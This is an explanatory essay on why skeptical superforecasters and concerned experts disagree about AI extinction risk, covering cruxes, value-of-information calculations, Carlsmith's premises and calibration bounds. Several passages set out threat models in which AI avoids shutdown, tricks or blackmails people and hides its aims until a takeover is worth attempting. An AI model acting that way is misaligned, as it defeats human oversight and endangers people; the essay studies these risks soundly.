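Adversarial collaborations often produce little change in belief. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scientists who had taken part in them. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The forecasters had less reason to change their minds than those scientists, because they had only arguments and each other's opinions, while the scientists had often run new studies together.

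### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, participants listed what they thought were the three best arguments on each side. The lists mostly matched. Concerned participants said the skeptics believed extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, which was one of the skeptics' own main points. The skeptics knew that the concerned group thought AI would be technically hard to control.

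The skeptics' version of the concerned group's list had at least one important gap. As a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed, it left out the group's first claim, that survival would require many things to go right. That claim mirrors the skeptics' own argument, so the skeptics may have learned most of the case for worrying without taking in the part that most directly answered them.

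Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because there were only 22 participants and the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched. They didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, though some volunteered that it hadn't. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the eleven concerned participants with the skeptics. Still, 80 hours of work should have been enough for participants to learn any arguments they didn't know, and the median skeptic's final forecast was 0.12%.

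### How much would an answer change someone's mind?

Arguments didn't bring the groups together, but events might. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of the main question. The researchers selected 33 for forecasts that took about ten minutes and developed four for forecasts that took about an hour. Nearly all of them had answers due by 2030.

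For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what risk of catastrophe they would forecast if it happened. The researchers then worked out the forecast each person ought to hold if it did not happen. Suppose a concerned participant currently says 25%, gives the event a 20% chance, and would fall to 6.2% if it occurred. The forecast without the event has to be 29.7%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average out to the current one:

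0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

This participant would be much less worried after good news, but expects to become slightly more worried when the good news fails to arrive.

Value of information, or VOI, combines these two changes into one number. It uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. A person who moves from forecast p to forecast q expects, if q is right, to improve that score by:

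gain(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The VOI is the average of the gains from the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. With logarithms to base 10, the example works out as follows:

| Answer to the crux | Chance | Change in forecast | Gain | Chance × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 25% to 6.2% | 0.0536 | 0.0107 |
| It does not happen | 80% | 25% to 29.7% | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
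| VOI | | | | 0.0127 |

Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person. The crux is worth about 5% of that, so it is about as informative as the typical concerned participant's best question.

The typical skeptic's best question was worth nearly 10% as much as an oracle that reveals the outcome. This doesn't mean the skeptics expected to change their minds more than the other side did, because an oracle is worth less to someone who is already almost sure of the outcome. It would be worth only 0.0034 to someone who says 0.1%, about a seventieth of its value to someone who says 25%. Someone at 0.1% also can't consistently expect a large change. If they saw a 10% chance of moving up to 1%, that would account for their whole 0.1% and leave no risk in the other nine cases out of ten.

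The groups gave these median answers for some of the cruxes. The starting medians were 25% and 0.1%:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Skeptical: chance of event | Skeptical: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
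| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Most people who have considered it carefully accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

(Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.)

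For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would pay attention if superforecasters became worried, but the median skeptic would not change their forecast at all if alignment researchers became less worried. The participants probably meant that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, there would presumably be new evidence that would persuade them too, not that they would simply copy their peers.

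Questions about some popular topics, namely faster US growth, compulsory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI, had zero VOI for the median member of each group. The wording may explain some of these results. The growth question used a threshold of 4%, which many participants thought wouldn't be especially surprising, so a question about much faster growth might have been more informative. For the concerned group, a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was more informative than any question for 2030.

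### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The answer to a question can be very informative to one person without bringing two people closer to agreement. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much less two people should expect to disagree once they know the answer. A negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more.

Suppose Alice is almost sure that AGI is coming and Bob is almost sure that it isn't, but both would put the risk of disaster at 60% if it came. AGI's arrival is an ideal crux for them because it accounts for their whole disagreement about the risk, and they would agree if it arrived. The researchers hoped to find a similar crux for 2030.

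Their best candidate was the question in the table above about whether METR or a similar project will conclude that the most advanced AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. One of the two versions of this question was the strongest source of expected agreement for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The next-best question was the strongest for only 7.

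Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair whose VOD was in the middle of the range, using the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

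The calculation needs a single probability for the event, so the researchers combined Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% by taking the geometric mean of their odds, the method Samotsvety used. That gives about 22%. The expected gap is then:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points

So the answer should close about 1 point of a 22.7-point gap. The published figure is 5.35% of the disagreement, because VOD measures disagreement with the logarithmic gains in both directions: what Blake would gain by adopting Yael's forecast if Yael were right, plus what Yael would gain by adopting Blake's if Blake were right. (The researchers also give an expected gap of 21.48 points, which comes from taking 5.35% off the original 22.7.)

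The reduction is small because Blake hardly moves in either case. Yael becomes more worried if evaluators find the capabilities, which widens the gap to 30 points, and only a little less worried if they don't. Most of the expected narrowing therefore comes from concerned forecasters becoming less worried after years without bad news, and very little comes from skeptics becoming more worried.

Even the expected narrowing of 1 point depends on whose probability one uses. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, which makes the average of Yael's two possible forecasts 22.9%, so Yael expects no narrowing. The 1 point comes from using the combined probability of 22%, which gives more weight to the reassuring answer. A crux can close much more of the gap when two people strongly disagree about whether the event will happen. Another skeptic, Flint, gave the same finding a 1% chance, while Riley, a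 concerned participant, gave it 55%, and the question was expected to remove 23% of their disagreement.

The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed sharply about how likely this finding was, with median forecasts of 1% and 25%. But some concerned participants said they would become less worried if evaluators found the capabilities, because it would mean safety testing was working. Others said they would become more worried because dangerous AI would seem closer.

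The median VOD for the question about alignment researchers implied a 10% increase in disagreement between the groups. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved theirs, but would rise to 33.8% if they didn't, which both sides thought more likely. The estimate of the skeptic paired with Riley would not change in either case.

### Do people know what would change their minds?

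All these figures depend on people correctly predicting their own reactions, and the study gives some reason to doubt that they did. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously.

More time to think could also turn an increase in estimated risk into a decrease. One question asked about two disasters caused by AI, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second at least ten times worse. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37% if both disasters happened. When participants spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers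 ranged from 6% to 90%.

The ranking of the cruxes is also uncertain because each group had only 11 people. To test whether the order held, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. Much of the skeptics' ranking looked like noise. The question about superforecasters changing their minds had a more stable position, ranking above each of the others in about 75% of the samples.

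Because of how the researchers recruited the concerned group, it may not represent other people who worry about AI. Worried machine learning academics, for example, might have been easier or harder to persuade. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, would have decided whether AI had caused a catastrophe, and a skeptic might not consider them neutral. Participants also predicted their reactions in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and anyone who has since changed their mind about AI would probably answer differently.

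### Looking for better questions

The adversarial collaboration might have used poor cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a more systematic way to find cruxes. They individually interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, defined as in the XPT, then named events that would substantially change that number. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given that an earlier event had happened, so the answers formed a branching diagram, or conditional tree.

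The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would affect their forecasts of extinction. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than every platform question. Among questions that would be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

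The best question from the interviews was about AI causing large-scale deaths and society failing to respond effectively. It had 6.3% of the value of a perfect oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It had 3.6% of the oracle's value.

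The ninefold advantage in informativeness is less impressive than it sounds, because forecasting platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction, so their most popular ones are a weak comparison. Even the best new question would leave most of a forecaster's uncertainty in place. The scores also came from only eight people, all relatively skeptical about AI risk, who made many of their forecasts very quickly. The interviews are still a promising but expensive way to find questions.

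McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts put more value on questions about AI's capabilities and whether researchers had managed to align it. All the experts were highly concerned and the superforecasters relatively skeptical, so the study can't show whether their preferences came from their training or from how worried they already were.

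## What do they disagree about?

The skeptics and the concerned group agreed on more than their final forecasts of 0.12% and 20% suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The groups also gave similar forecasts for a broad set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with a median of 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and people rating their own lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

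They expected the harm at very different times:

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger stressed the disagreement about timing, but the severity of the outcomes matters too. Including milder outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the groups' medians from about 170 to less than 5, and extending the deadline to a thousand years then cuts it to 1.3. But measured in percentage points, including milder outcomes widens the gap from 20 to 27, and extending the deadline then narrows it to 10.

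The skeptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, so most of their 7.6% probably came from futures in which AI makes life much worse without killing most people. They were more worried than the concerned group about people misusing AI in ways that badly damage human well-being, with a median of 4% against 2%. The groups disagreed mainly about what AI would do on its own. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the skeptics gave 0.02%. Their medians for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

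They also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Four narrower disputes account for much of this difference.

### How soon could AI far surpass people?

The skeptics gave several reasons why AI could outperform people at most mental work by 2100 and still not be the main force in the world for another 350 years. Some compared AI to self-driving cars, saying it might handle 95% of cognitive tasks but still need people for some important ones in the remaining 5%. Others expected AI's physical skills to lag far behind its mental ones, which would make it hard for AI to control resources. Several thought that language models would need new conceptual breakthroughs, or would run out of useful training data. The skeptics also gave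 a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

The concerned participants thought far more capable AI could soon follow human-level AI, because human-level AI could do AI research. It would be cheaper and faster than human researchers, and each improvement would speed up the next. They thought AI could act in the physical world without robots, by paying people to act for it, tricking or blackmailing them into it, or using computer systems that already control physical equipment.

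The concerned group gave a median chance of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would become more worried about an existential catastrophe, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Explosive growth would show that AI had become very powerful, but it might also show that people could control it.

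By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts no longer disagreed much about when AGI would arrive, with median dates within three years of each other. Both groups also took seriously the possibility of enormous effects soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on average, experts gave an 11% chance, and superforecasters 8.5%, that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans. Forecasters can still give similar forecasts for different reasons. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed AI companies' high valuations and rapid construction of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenue dramatically without more staff.

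### Would AI develop dangerous goals?

Many skeptics argued that an AI could have a vast range of goals and that few of them would require killing everyone. An advanced AI might be indifferent to people. Blake, one of the skeptics, pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes without trying to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Others argued that an AI would usually have easier ways to get what it wanted than violence and deception. They also expected AI trained on human data to pick up human values.

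The concerned group's main reply was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would adopt many of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any task. An AI that didn't want people dead might still kill them because they could switch it off, or because its projects used up the land and energy they needed. If this is right, counting only the goals that directly involve killing people greatly underestimates the danger.

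Stella, a concerned participant, argued that limiting an AI's goals might not solve the problem, because someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and a system limited for safety might be too weak to stop it. Stella also doubted that training on human behaviour would produce human values. A person can learn to predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal, and an AI might likewise learn to imitate people while working very differently inside. It could then behave well in familiar situations but dangerously in new ones.

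Instrumental convergence is a better reply to the cockroach argument than to the objection about the drawbacks of seeking power. Even if almost any goal gives an AI some reason to seek power, the AI might have stronger reasons to cooperate, especially if people or other AI systems would punish an attempt to take over. The skeptics accepted that dangerous goals were possible but wanted evidence that they were likely, and in 2023 the concerned group had mostly theoretical arguments.

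### How hard is it to kill everyone?

The skeptics thought that even a terrible disaster would leave survivors. One considered an all-out nuclear war highly likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%. Another gave the example of Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town of nearly 10,000 people reachable only by air or sea. A third noted that about three-quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming in rural areas, so more than seven million people might survive there alone, well above the study's population threshold for an existential catastrophe.

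Concerned participants replied that these examples assume the world stays as it is. Pascal imagined AI first producing annual growth of 15%, then more than 100% some years later, and only after that becoming able to cause a catastrophe. By then, few people might still live in inaccessible places, and AI could know exactly where they were. Others argued that people's failure to think of a way to kill everyone is weak evidence that a much more intelligent system couldn't find one.

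This dispute explains only part of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, an outcome that doesn't require finding the last survivors, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The concerned group's median was still 32 times the skeptics', though this ratio was much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe.

### Would society respond in time?

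Most skeptics expected people to notice trouble and react. One of them, James, compared society to an immune system, saying that harm done by an AI would provoke a response that made the next incident less likely. James also described a "warning paradox", in which the more safety researchers worry about AI, the more they work to make it safe. James's forecast was low partly because these researchers were so worried.

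The concerned group was less confident that warnings would prompt an adequate response. Riley pointed to nuclear near misses, the spread of nuclear weapons and the slow response to climate change. Regulation often comes years after the first problems. Competition could also encourage recklessness, because a company that takes a small risk of catastrophe for a large chance of wealth keeps the wealth while everyone shares the risk.

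Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes seriously both the possibility that people would respond to AI failures in time and the possibility that they would not. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and people have largely refrained from human cloning, so societies can turn away from a technology that looks useful. Carlsmith thought that a series of increasingly serious AI failures could lead to recalls, laws and even international bans. That process could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from their mistakes, or if safe systems cost more or worked less well than risky ones, because cautious developers would then fall behind. An AI with long-term goals might also behave well for years after its release, until an open attempt to gain power was worth the risk of being caught, which would leave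 people with no warnings to respond to.

LEAP's panelists had much the same disagreement in 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. Some expected warning events to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it was the kind of government action that the skeptics had expected.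 Forecasters still disagree about whether such action would be enough against a much more capable system.

### Two starting points

These disputes reflected different ideas about what normally happens. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when they encountered more intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

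A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone draws a starting probability, and the choice can matter more than any later argument. Under Laplace's rule of succession, something that has happened s times in n trials has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next trial. Humanity has survived at least 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a 1/2,002 chance, or about 0.05%, of extinction in the next century. If someone instead uses ten large animal species that encountered humans for the first time, and four of them died out, the rule gives the next species in that position a 5/12 chance of dying out, or 42%. The second probability is more than 800 times the first, although both calculations are correct.

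Humanity's long survival is weak evidence about what AI more intelligent than people would do, because no such AI existed during that time. The comparison with other species isn't close either. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't give one species power over another. More importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI systems they build. Carlsmith still thinks that creating agents much more intelligent than humans calls for extreme caution.

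Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, still held these starting points after a detailed discussion on a call. Wesley compared AI to a car that keeps accelerating without brakes, and argued that not having crashed yet is a poor reason to expect the drive to end safely. Blake wouldn't be surprised by a crash, but thought that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1.

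Wesley then tried to find out which part of the argument Blake rejected. Blake accepted that AI might become powerful enough to cause extinction, thought existing safeguards looked inadequate and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how those views could lead to a forecast of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a huge number of possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those possibilities should turn out well for humans. They ran out of time without settling the question, and Wesley doubted that forecasts could resolve most of their disagreements.

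The groups also disagreed about how much to trust theoretical arguments. Blake remarked that "reality usually overwhelms theory" unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. The skeptics would take a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour much more seriously than another argument that such behaviour was possible. Concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several logical steps, partly because they thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new. They acknowledged that many convincing predictions about new technology have been wrong. But someone who waits for demonstrations may learn too late about a danger that appears only once AI is very capable.

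### How small differences compound

Many skeptics thought of extinction as the end of a long chain of events, each of which might not happen. Multiplying the probabilities of these events can turn moderate disagreements about each one into a very large disagreement about the outcome. If a catastrophe requires six steps and each has a 75% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.75⁶, or 18%. If each step has a 33% chance, it is 0.33⁶, or 0.13%. These results are close to the two groups' final medians of 20% and 0.12%, although the forecasts for each step differ only by a factor of about 2.3.

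Concerned participants often applied the same reasoning to survival. If survival requires six things to go right and each has a 75% chance, humanity has an 18% chance of surviving and an 82% chance of catastrophe. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the skeptics' approach "default-success" and the concerned group's "default-failure". Someone who thinks each step is fairly likely can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they treat catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires every step to happen.

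In a real example, the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI and estimate the probability of each of its six premises. They worked alone at first, then discussed the questions as a team and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports the results. The last column of the table below divides Carlsmith's estimate by theirs.

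| Premise, assuming the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
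| This leads to nearly all humans permanently losing power | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% | 25 |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did, with a combined probability of 42% compared to his 21%. Their overall risk estimate is lower only because they were more optimistic about what would happen after people deploy dangerous systems. They differed most on whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. This fits the skeptics' confidence that society would respond, and suggests that these superforecasters did not simply dismiss advanced AI as hype.

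Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a question of ethics, because it concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently. Without that premise, the ratio falls from 25 to about 10. Carlsmith also found little reason in the superforecasters' written arguments to change the original estimates substantially, and suspected that the disagreement was more about how to weigh the considerations than about which ones mattered.

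Even one person's total can shift a lot when the estimates for individual steps change slightly. Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate from 5% to more than 10% by May 2022. Changing the first five figures from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the result. No figure changes by more than 12 percentage points, and few people could defend an estimate of any of these steps to within that margin.

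### When multiplying steps misleads

The superforecasters' forecast for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their separate answers. Part of the difference may come from multiplying medians, since the product of the medians isn't necessarily the median of each person's product. Another possible reason, and a common objection to this method, is that people don't fully take into account that the earlier steps have already happened.

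Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. If AI is hard to control, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true should give each step a 50% chance when considering it separately. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the correct answer is:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The steps are correlated because they depend on the same unknown fact. If the first one happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second rises from 50% to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third is 89%. Multiplying gives the right answer if the forecaster uses these higher numbers. Carlsmith's later premises are conditional on the earlier ones, so the structure is mathematically sound, but forecasters may not raise their later estimates enough.

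A chain of premises can also leave out some routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's covers only catastrophes by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways, and Carlsmith says there are many other reasons to worry about AI. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These estimates imply a risk of at least 2.4%, more than ten times the 0.2% from multiplying the probabilities of the six premises. The later deadline could explain much of the difference, but the comparison still shows how much a forecast can depend on which scenarios the question covers and how it is broken into steps.

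In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects to Carlsmith's whole framing. Carlsmith's steps describe how a catastrophe could happen, which might encourage readers to treat safety as the default. Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The AI researcher Nate Soares has similarly suggested that it may be more natural to think of catastrophe as something that could happen in many ways.

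These objections weaken the case for very low forecasts, but they don't automatically support very high ones. Multiplying the probabilities of conditions for survival can cause the same error. If six such conditions each have a 50% chance and are correlated as in the example above, the chance of survival is 27%, but multiplying gives 1.6%. Forecasters on either side can therefore become overconfident by listing many requirements for the outcome they consider unlikely.

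### How much depends on the speed of progress?

LEAP's 2026 survey helps separate beliefs about how quickly AI will improve from beliefs about how dangerous it would be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These were the median forecasts:

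| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The speed of AI progress makes a large difference to forecasts, but much less than the size of the disagreement in 2023. Suppose two people accept these medians and disagree only about speed, with one certain that progress will be slow and the other certain that it will be rapid. Their forecasts for 2100 will be 2% and 10%, which differ by a factor of 5. The final medians in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of about 170. If speed accounted for a factor of 5 there too, disagreements about goals, survival and society's response would account for the remaining factor of more than 30.

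This comparison is rough. LEAP's question was about a 10% death toll, and its scenarios describe progress only up to 2030, so two people who both assume slow progress until then could still expect very different things from the next 70 years. But the XPT result was similar, since assuming AGI by 2070 closed only part of the gap between its experts and superforecasters.

The LEAP experts also disagreed about which disasters AI would be responsible for. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Some thought AI would be involved in so much that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were also substantial. Two experts could therefore expect the same pandemic or war but disagree about whether to attribute it to AI.

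### Recruitment and trust

The researchers chose the 2023 participants for their opposing views, so a large gap between the groups was almost certain before any discussion. That gap shows how far apart thoughtful people can be, but it isn't an estimate of the typical difference between experts and superforecasters.

The XPT didn't select people for their views on AI, but its experts were much more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% against 9%). Members of that movement may have influenced each other's forecasts. People who were already worried about AI may also have joined the movement, or chosen to work on the problem, because of that worry. Attendance figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A view influenced by friends and colleagues could still be right.

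The social explanation also applies to the skeptics. Superforecasters have their own community, which respects base rates and has a history of success on questions where dramatic change was rare. Habits that may have served them well on those questions could still mislead them about AI. Karger mentioned another possible explanation in the interview. People's forecasts of different risks were correlated in the XPT, which might reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. If so, the two groups would still disagree somewhat about AI even if they knew the same things about it.

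The cruxes are more direct evidence of whom people trusted. Each group's best crux for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Each group trusted the other less, though to different degrees. Learning whether superforecasters had become much more worried would be worth 0.43% of the most informative possible answer to the median concerned participant, and 1.15% to the median skeptic. Learning whether alignment researchers had become much less worried would be worth 2.43% to the median concerned participant and nothing to the median skeptic.

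Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said their forecasts wouldn't change if those researchers changed their minds. Gus, one of the skeptics, said the researchers seemed to think very differently and weren't convincing now, so there was little reason to follow them if they changed their minds, though Gus would want to know why they had. It is reasonable to discount people whose methods seem unreliable, but this makes the disagreement harder to resolve, because each side discounts some of the people best placed to point out its errors.

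## Can two well-calibrated forecasters give very different probabilities?

Two well-calibrated forecasters can give very different probabilities on a single question. Over a large set of questions they can disagree often, but one can't be consistently higher than the other. So the gap between the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% doesn't by itself prove that either group was miscalibrated. If the same gap kept appearing across many questions of the same kind, it would prove that at least one group was miscalibrated. Applying this to AI is difficult mostly because the questions are hard to choose.

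### A large gap on one question

Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and Nina and Omar forecast the probability that it shows a 1 or a 2. Before they learn anything about the roll, both say one in three. A friend then tells Nina whether the die shows a 1, and separately tells Omar whether it shows a 2.

If the die shows a 1, Nina knows the event has happened and says 100%. Omar knows only that the roll isn't a 2. That leaves five equally likely numbers, including 1, so he says 20%. Their forecasts are 80 percentage points apart, although they agree about how dice work and neither has made a mistake.

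| Roll | Nina | Omar | Is it a 1 or a 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | Yes |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | Yes |
| 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 20% | 20% | No |

Over many rolls, Nina says 20% five times out of six. The event happens in one-fifth of those cases, when the roll is a 2. When she says 100%, it always happens. She is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is Omar by the same count, yet their forecasts differ by 80 percentage points on a third of all rolls.

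The die is a concrete version of an example in *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019). The paper describes two experts who have different information but share a worldview, meaning that either would reach the other's conclusion if they knew exactly what the other knew. Nina and Omar disagree only because the friend told them different things, and they could end the disagreement by telling each other what they heard.

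### How often can two people be that far apart?

Burdzy and Pal proved that no other arrangement of evidence produces gaps of 80 points more often than the die does. For any gap d greater than one half, the chance that two such forecasters differ by d or more is at most:

2(1 − d)/(2 − d)

| Gap of at least | Largest possible share of cases |
|---|---|
| 51 points | 66% |
| 60 points | 57% |
| 80 points | 33% |
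| 90 points | 18% |
| 99 points | 2% |

The mathematician Jim Pitman had earlier found a slightly looser limit, 40%, with a much shorter argument. If two forecasts are at least 80 points apart, one must be 20% or lower and the other 80% or higher. Whether or not the event happens, one of the two forecasters will have given that outcome a probability of 20% or less. Outcomes that a calibrated forecaster considers that unlikely occur at most 20% of the time, so this can happen to each forecaster in at most 20% of all cases, and to one or the other in at most 40%. Gaps of 80 points or more therefore can't be more common than that. Lowering the limit from 40% to one third took a long and difficult proof.

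The formula doesn't apply to gaps of 50 points or less, which can occur on every forecast. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains on odd days and never on even days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, and their forecasts always differ by 50 points.

These limits apply even if the two people started from different beliefs. Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, point out that assuming shared starting beliefs is mathematically equivalent to assuming that both people are calibrated, meaning that whenever either gives a probability, the event happens with that frequency among all the cases in which they give it. The limits therefore hold for any two people who are calibrated on the same set of questions, even if they reason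 in completely different ways.

In a larger group of forecasters, some pair can disagree widely more often. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, proved that among n calibrated forecasters, the chance that some pair's probabilities differ by d or more is at most n(1 − d)/(2 − d), or 1 if that is smaller. Some pair can be at least 80 percentage points apart in half of all cases with three forecasters, and in every case with six.

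Samotsvety's eleven estimates of AI takeover spanned 88.5 percentage points. The formula gives a limit above 1 for a gap that large among eleven people, so the range alone can't prove that any of them was miscalibrated. But that limit is for the worst case, in which everyone has different evidence, arranged to produce as much disagreement as possible. Samotsvety's members had discussed the same report together, so differences in evidence probably don't explain most of their range.

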